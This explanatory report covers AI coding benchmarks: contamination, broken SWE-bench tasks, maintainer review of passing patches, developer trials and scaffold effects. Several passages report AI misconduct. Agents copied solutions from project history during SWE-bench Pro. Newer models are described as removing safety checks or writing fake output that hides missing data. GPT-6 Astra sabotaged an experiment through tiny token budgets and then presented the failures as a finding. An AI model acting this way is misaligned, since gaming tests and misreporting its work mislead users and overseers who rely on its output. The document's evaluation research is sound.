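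This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many they could recall, because OpenAI published selected examples and no rates. A model that can recall a fix when prompted also may not use it during a test. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* tested for memorisation more systematically, with two exercises. In one, the model had to name the file that needed changing from the issue text alone. In the other, it had to reproduce the corrected function from the issue and the current file, without exploring the rest of the project. The results suggested that memory accounted for part of the gains on SWE-bench Verified. However, a model can also do well on the first exercise if it knows how Django arranges its files, without having memorised any particular fix.

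Anthropic tested whether memorisation could explain Claude Mythos Preview's lead. An automated auditor compared every patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the fix, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed each task on which any of the compared models had produced a suspicious patch, and recalculated the scores. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

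Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, concluded that memorisation was not the main explanation, and the recalculation supports this. But when the company put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell while the new model's stayed about the same. The suspicious tasks were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for the new one, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new model may have memorised some of them.

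Contamination can inflate models' scores and also hide differences between them. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the tasks by its own reasoning and another can solve 80%. If both have memorised the answers to half the tasks, chosen at random, they score 80% and 90%. The gap between their scores has halved, although their abilities have not changed.

By 1 September 2026, when Vals AI last updated its results, the top scores on SWE-bench Verified were these:

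| Model | Score | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 161.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 155.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 161.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 158.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | not available |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 162.5 |

Claude Opus 5 passed 485 tasks and failed 15. If OpenAI was right about the 82 flawed tasks, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of them. It probably passed some by correctly guessing what the tests required and others from memory, but we can't tell how many of each from the total score. A score of 97% is therefore poor evidence that the model would correctly fix 97 out of 100 new issues of the same kind.

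The scores are also useless for ranking these models. All seven lie within two points of each other, or ten tasks out of 500. For a model with a true success rate of 96%, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Claude Fable 5 has the highest ECI in the table and the lowest coding score. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a higher coding score even though its ECI is seven points lower, a gap of about six months at the recent pace of progress. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, so it has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

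### A real stall in one skill

Sometimes a flat score is accurate. A company may put its effort into other abilities, or its methods may stop working for one kind of task, while the model keeps improving elsewhere. This can happen because, as the experiments on training have shown, training in one domain doesn't improve every other domain equally.

Google's Gemini Flash models may be an example. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.8%, and its three successors scored 79.6%, 80.8% and 80.0%. The last of them used about four times as many tokens per task as the first. These models probably improved little at this kind of repair, though a scaffold that doesn't suit them could have the same effect. Other models scored more than 95% on the same tasks in the same scaffold, so the benchmark itself can't have held the Flash models back. Low general capability can't explain their scores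 either, because Gemini 3.7 Flash has an ECI of 157.1, about two points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 15.6 points more on the benchmark.

Alibaba's Qwen models are harder to interpret. Their coding score fell from 72.8% for Qwen 3.6 Max Preview to 68.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max, then rose to 85.6% for Qwen 3.8 Max, while their ECI rose steadily from 149.3 to 153.6 and then 156.4. Qwen 3.7 Max may have been worse at coding than its predecessor, or something may have gone wrong in how it worked with the scaffold. The quick recovery is consistent with either explanation.

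Outside coding, models seem to have barely developed the ability to learn from practice, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures whether models improve as they repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. By July 2026, it had found little evidence that they did. The record ECI had risen for years by then, so a model can become much more capable in general and still gain little from its own experience.

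The plateau of February 2026 was different. If models had stopped getting better at repairing software, their scores should also have stalled on other tests of that skill and on the harder tasks within SWE-bench Verified. But scores on SWE-bench Pro were rising fast, and success on the one-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since GPT-5. Later scores also make a lasting stall hard to believe, even if memory accounts for some of the gains.

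### A rise that overstates progress

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require larger changes and cover four programming languages instead of one. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Five months later, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation.

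An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

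Many of the faults were familiar from the first audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Strict tests like this make models look worse than they are. Other instructions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which makes models look better than they are. The engineers identified weak testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

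The top score could overstate or understate the model's ability. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks and failing 144. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests could account for about 69 of those passes. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a correct solution fail, unless the model guessed the hidden requirements or already knew the fix.

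Some agents also found the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June after models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history. According to The Decoder, replacing it with another benchmark, DeepSWE, raised the index score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73, which the old index had wrongly ranked higher. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

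The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reran SWE-bench Pro with these routes closed for its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It blocked access to GitHub and hid the project's history until the agent had finished. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic had published. Copying therefore can't explain most of the rise in scores up to Opus 4.6, although CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around its restrictions. Some of the rise may also come from better scaffolds, since GPT-5 did much better in Codex than in the plain command-line scaffold CAIS used.

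Models became much better at the kind of work in SWE-bench Pro, but the 57-point rise is a poor measure of how much better, because it also reflects weak tests, leaked answers and changes in scaffolds. Someone who used it to correct the impression left by SWE-bench Verified would have been right that models were improving, but probably wrong about how much.

### Telling a stalled test from a stalled skill

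The most direct way to find out why a score has stopped rising is to look at the tasks that models still fail. If several strong models fail the same task and their patches look correct to an experienced programmer, the test is probably flawed. If the patches are wrong, the models still have room to improve. Tasks that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones are also worth checking. Such audits used to be slow and expensive, but OpenAI now uses AI agents for much of the work. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* points out why audits matter: flawed questions can favour weaker models over better ones.

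Fixing the faults and rerunning the test gives a rough idea of how much they affected scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with strict time limits. After Anthropic applied the maintainers' latest corrections and raised the limits to four hours, about four times the original, the score rose to 92.1%. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with the same changes. The flaws and time limits had lowered both models' scores and understated the gap between them. Anthropic changed the tasks and the limits together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

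Other tests of the same skill are useful when the first one has too little room at the top. The developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a framework for building websites, gave 17 models 21 programming tasks each and ran every task three times. Five of those models were within two points of one another on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Ruby on Rails tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 92% |
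| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.8% | 71% |

The top five now span 14 points. With only 63 attempts per model, a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra is large enough to suggest a real difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash comes last of the six on both tests, which suggests that its weakness is in coding generally and not just in one set of tasks.

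Harder tests leave even more room for scores to rise. One is Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 46.5% of the benchmark's tasks by the basic standard, which leaves out judgements of design and style. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8%, even though Fable 5 had beaten it on SWE-bench Verified by 95.0% to 82.6%. Later that month, Snorkel AI (2026) reported 62.1% for Claude Opus 5. On MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch over periods of up to weeks, the best score in July was 56%. These benchmarks may have the same faults that the audits found in the SWE-bench tests, but they show that models near the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified still differ and still fail at many programming tasks.

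Fresh tasks are the best protection against contamination, provided that their answers weren't public when the model was trained. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where it scored 97.6%, against 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The competition took place after Anthropic had gathered Mythos Preview's training data, so memorised solutions can't explain the result. A company choosing a coding assistant can similarly test models on bugs from its own private code.

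Rewriting old questions is an easier alternative. Anthropic suspected contamination in CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and changed 100 of them so that the answers were different but about as hard to find. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that memorization had not raised their scores much. Anthropic also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, in its training data, but few of those questions were easy to rewrite, so it left the benchmark out of its report.

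If the ECI rises while a coding score stays flat, models in general are still improving, but either the coding test has stopped measuring progress or the models' coding skill may have stalled. The ECI also isn't independent of coding, because the benchmarks Epoch AI lists behind it include SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and MirrorCode. Only results from other coding tests can show which explanation is right, as they did for the plateau of February 2026 and for the Gemini Flash models.

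The trend across many benchmarks is also a check on scores that rise suspiciously fast. *How good is Mythos?* found that Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the recent trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. The difference could come from a real strength in coding, which would fit the usual profile of Claude models, or from memorised fixes.

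## From passing tests to usable work

SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests. A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into it, may still reject a passing patch if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or will make later changes harder. If they would reject many passing patches, a coding score is an unreliable guide even to coding ability.

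### How maintainers judged patches that had passed

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all from these three projects. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

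The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any proposed change, either accepting a patch or asking for changes and giving a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which normally count against a patch, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR also needed to know how strict its reviewers were, so it mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to an acceptable patch on average, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

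adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68.

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% scores 50%, and a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human fixes would score 100%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but produced an acceptable patch on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. It got similar results when it counted a patch as a success if maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

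The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The sample included only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, since their own projects had merged them. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and some of that variation may be due to one strict reviewer.

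METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of overly strict tests suggests that more failing patches may be acceptable, but METR's results hardly changed when it corrected for the rate it had found.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which the tests were too weak to detect. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

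None of this establishes a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults.

### Time horizons under a stricter standard

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the estimates of human working time that come with SWE-bench Verified.

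| Model | 50% time horizon, by the tests | 50% time horizon, by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stricter standard cut the time horizon to about a sixth. This looks larger than the fall in acceptance rates because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. With the average slope from METR's original tasks, a model with an 8-minute horizon still has a 17% chance of completing a 50-minute task, so a drop from 50% to 17% on 50-minute tasks is enough to produce the whole change.

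The individual figures are rough. Most tasks in the benchmark are short and of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate its curves beyond most of the data. It also seems to have used the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for the human-written fixes they rejected. If so, part of the fall reflects strictness that applied to human-written fixes too. A time horizon also depends heavily on the tasks and the standard used to judge them. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's own tasks, 39 minutes by SWE-bench's tests and 2 minutes by the maintainers' judgement.

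### The dispute over merge rates

METR's data also started an argument about whether models had become better at programming at all. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but METR regards this as weak evidence. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

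The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further. It looked only at the acceptance rates, which seemed not to have improved since early 2025. To check this, it compared three descriptions of the data: a steady rise, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and no change. It left out one model, fitted each description to the other four, predicted the missing model's acceptance rate, and repeated this for every model. The average squared error of the predictions is a Brier score, and lower is better.

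| Description | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| No change | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The flat line won, and the author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

Five models are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose the true acceptance rates of five models, released at equal intervals, are 24%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 36%, but by chance the measured rates are 20%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 40%. The same method then gives the flat line a Brier score of 0.0078 and the steady rise 0.0092, so the flat line scores better even though the true rate has risen by half. Leaving out one of five points changes the slope of a fitted line a good deal but barely changes the average, so a short and noisy series favours the flat line. In METR's data, the flat line even scored better than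 the step up in late 2024, which the author thought might well have happened.

Any improvement during 2025 would also have been hard to detect. The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months later. If maintainers accepted 40% of each model's passing patches, the increase would add about five accepted patches on 95 tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

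Some readers also objected to the choice of models. Three of the five belong to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line, so the series doesn't follow each company's strongest model over time. It also stops just before Claude Opus 4.5, the model that many programmers credit with the biggest change. The post's postscript concedes that later models may have been better, but adds that people had made the same claim throughout 2025, when the acceptance rates did not support it. That is a good reason to want more measurements like METR's. The existing ones are consistent with either a modest rise or no rise, and they don't cover the models of 2026.

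### Jamie Twiss and the impossible repair

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss went further in a guest article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, claiming that coding assistants had stopped improving in 2025 and had recently begun to get worse. Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which supplies risk models to lenders, and uses a lot of AI-generated code. In a passage reprinted by the blogger birdwatcher (2026), Twiss writes that assistants used to fail visibly, through bad syntax or faulty logic, whereas newer models such as GPT-5 often write code that runs without errors but doesn't do its job. They may remove safety checks or produce fake output in the right format.

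The test behind the article was small. According to hapticpaper's summary, *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that failed because it referred to a column missing from a data table. No repair to the code could supply the missing data. Older versions tended to point out the problem or add checks for it, whereas newer ones were more likely to write code that ran but hid the problem. If the missing column held borrowers' incomes, such code might fill it with invented numbers, and a lender might not notice until borrowers defaulted.

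One impossible task given to one company's models can't show that coding assistants in general have declined. A model may become better at repairing real bugs and worse at reporting that a bug can't be repaired. But Twiss did identify a fault that SWE-bench can't detect, because every task in that benchmark has a fix written by a human.

METR's review gives Twiss some support on GPT-5. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's time horizon by the maintainers' standard was only a quarter as long. The review doesn't support a general decline, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five models and had the longest time horizon by both standards.

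### Reports of a sharp improvement in late 2025

While Twiss was complaining of a decline, other programmers were reporting improvement. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy added some caveats, but thought the models had become better, more persistent and more coherent over long tasks. The software author Martin Fowler dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand late that year after almost four decades of programming.

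Such accounts were common by the following spring. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved towards using agents. One engineer, a former sceptic, guessed that a task that used to take a week now took two days.

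A small improvement in a model can make a large difference to its users. Fowler quotes Simon Willison's idea that models improve gradually until they cross an invisible line, after which they can solve many harder problems. An agent that has to get all 20 steps of a job right completes 36% of such jobs if it succeeds at 95% of steps, and 67% if it succeeds at 98%. Someone who has to check the work and redo two jobs in three may save no time, while someone who redoes one in three may save a great deal.

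Some of the suddenness probably had other causes. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code, so part of the gain may come from the scaffold. He also notes that the Christmas holiday gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new tools, which would cluster their reports even if the tools had improved gradually.

These reports come from months when the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points. Programmers noticed a large change in usefulness that barely showed up in the scores, whereas METR's maintainers had found that scores on the same benchmark overstated how useful agents were. The reports conflict less with the gloomier accounts than they seem to, because they describe newer models. Twiss singled out GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the newest model in METR's study dated from September, while Karpathy and Fowler were describing models released from November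 onwards.

People who judge finished work have also found gains in later models. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The main score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects than their predecessors did. Because the projects range from architecture and video to data analysis and web applications, the increase is evidence that the models' work has become more usable in general, not only in programming.

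### Trials with developers

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and METR has tried to measure the saving directly. Its trials test a person working with an AI system, so they can't isolate the model's contribution. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. This surprised METR, because leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the result slightly less surprising.

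METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

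METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI saves the most time will underestimate the saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR believes the true saving was larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

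Time saved is also different from value gained, and METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a May 2026 survey. For example, an agent might take one hour to build a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. If nobody would have made the chart without AI, the nine hours "saved" overstate its value.

A more recent pilot avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same script, which gives a model extra training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task can't represent all programming, but the result is more direct evidence of progress than a comparison of test scores because it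 measures what people got done.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models, working without human help, on the kind of work it pays its staff to do. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task.

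In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded AI models' results against the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would be willing to hand a task over to a model that met all of them.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score does not mean that two thirds of the work is done. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was unreadable. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected all of these pieces or sent them back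 for revision. Someone has to find such mistakes before anyone can fix them, which takes up part of the time saved.

The benefit can rise suddenly once a model meets the whole standard. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered also keeps the average score down, so a flat average in this trial would not prove that models had stopped improving.

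In the November round, Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but still not as well as an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of trials that use models as graders.

| Model | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
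| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October, the two leaders were level on Epoch AI's work tasks, though three points apart on the ECI. Their ECI scores were about level in November, but they were 17 points apart on the tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra gained about five ECI points over its predecessor without improving on these tasks.

Chance could account for some of the gap in November. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is more than twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap also reflects one employer's standards, including its preferences for charts.

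The model with the higher general ECI can be the worse one at software engineering. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model came first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering, yet they describe it as bad at software engineering.

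## How the software around a model changes its score

In published tests that replaced only the scaffold, the same model's score changed by 0 to 48 percentage points. A scaffold controls many small details of a run, and any of them can determine whether the model passes a task.

### One run, step by step

In the SymPy task, where an agent has to repair the function kernS, the scaffold first builds the context. The context starts with a preamble of standing instructions and tool descriptions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this preamble at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 800 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The wording of the instructions can determine whether the model passes a task. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests, because otherwise it might rename a function as part of a sensible repair and then fail tests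 that use the old name. Instructions can also conflict. In a set of web research tasks examined in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's instructions required a blank answer when the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models submitted an explanation, which the grader treated as a wrong answer.

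The scaffold also offers the model tools. To look at kernS, the model might call a tool named "read". OpenCode has one, but in Goose, another open-source scaffold, the model has to read text files through the command line. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in each scaffold. The model tried to call unavailable tools 69 times in Goose, nearly always to read a file, and never in OpenCode. Other models in Goose used the command line without trouble, so a missing tool can make one model fail a task without affecting another.

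Next, the scaffold parses the output to find the model's request. If the output hits a length limit before the request is complete, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended with output cut off in this way, and 33 of those failed. Parsing can also break when a company changes its interface. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini no longer accepted a setting that many scaffolds relied on to mark where the output should end, so developers had to update those scaffolds before testing the models.

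The scaffold then runs the command and returns the result. If the command fails, the model can use the error message to try something else. In a sample of Harness-Bench runs, agents recovered from about 90% of tool errors. Other errors are unrelated to the model. For example, a company's server may refuse a request because too many have arrived at once. The scaffold can wait and retry with little delay, but if it silently gives up, the task fails and the benchmark counts it as a wrong answer.

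Each step lengthens the history, which may eventually become longer than the model can receive. At that point mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. This happened in 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B at the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, although the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history instead, which can remove something the model still needs. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the scaffold Nanobot, a notice replaced the result of a tool call before the model received that result. In one repair task, the agent kept rereading small parts of the source and didn't start writing its repair until its 46th request.

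After the model edits kernS, some scaffolds have it check the result, for example by rerunning the user's expression. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. But agents may check more often when a task is going well, so checking may not have caused all of the difference.

Finally, the scaffold stops the run when the model declares the task finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. Epoch AI's scaffold submits whatever the agent has written when the tokens run out, so a correct repair counts even if the agent was still testing it. Scaffolds also differ in how they fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models and found that, with both, Goose usually stopped without a solution, whereas OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one.

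### Large gaps with the model fixed

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. These gaps equal 55 and 75 tasks on the full benchmark, and both are well above the six-point spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a benchmark, especially for weaker models.

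The Holistic Agent Leaderboard contains much larger gaps. Kapoor and colleagues ran models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds: SWE-Agent, designed for repairing code, and a generalist scaffold meant for many benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% |
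| o4-mini, high reasoning | 50% | 2% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 46% | 0% |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini differed by two tasks in SWE-Agent and by 22 in the generalist scaffold. The generalist scores alone would make o4-mini look almost unable to program.

Kapoor and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but their other results rule out the simplest explanations. The generalist scaffold didn't lack tools. It had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and mini-SWE-agent gets good results on the same benchmark with only a command line. The generalist scaffold also wasn't poor in general. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, o4-mini with low reasoning scored 58% in it and 48% in a scaffold built for online research. The setting that OpenAI removed from o3 and o4-mini can't explain everything, because GPT-4.1 also scored only 2%.

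The most likely cause is a poor fit between the scaffold and this benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues added only minimal instructions and set-up code for each benchmark. That may be enough for a question with a short answer, but SWE-bench requires working changes to a particular codebase. Liu and Han cite a similar result from another study, where one scaffold scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The Claude models seem to have been less affected by the sparse set-up, though nobody has tested why.

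A change of scaffold can also reverse the ranking of two models. On 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 scored 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in a scaffold called SeeAct, but in one called Browser-Use, GPT-5 scored 32.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0%.

### Small gaps between widely used scaffolds

In a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev found much smaller differences. They tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, running each combination once on each of 50 command-line tasks.

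| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and chance could explain nearly all of that. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. Vats and Golev conclude that a scaffold affects token use far more than success.

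The 40-fold figure is doubtful, however. Vats and Golev added up the model's input and output tokens for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, but for Goose they had only the total that Goose reported. With Qwen, that total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that resends its instructions and history to the model every turn. Yao and colleagues counted tokens at the interface to the model and found an average of 249,000 per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode, a 1.3-fold difference. They used different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy with the 40-fold figure. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose tokens Vats and Golev counted in the same way, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

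Liu and Han tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold, a control that most such studies lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run. Changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold led consistently. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, 445 of which could be scored. Comparing each pair of scaffolds for each model gave twelve differences, and eight of them had a 90% interval within five points of zero.

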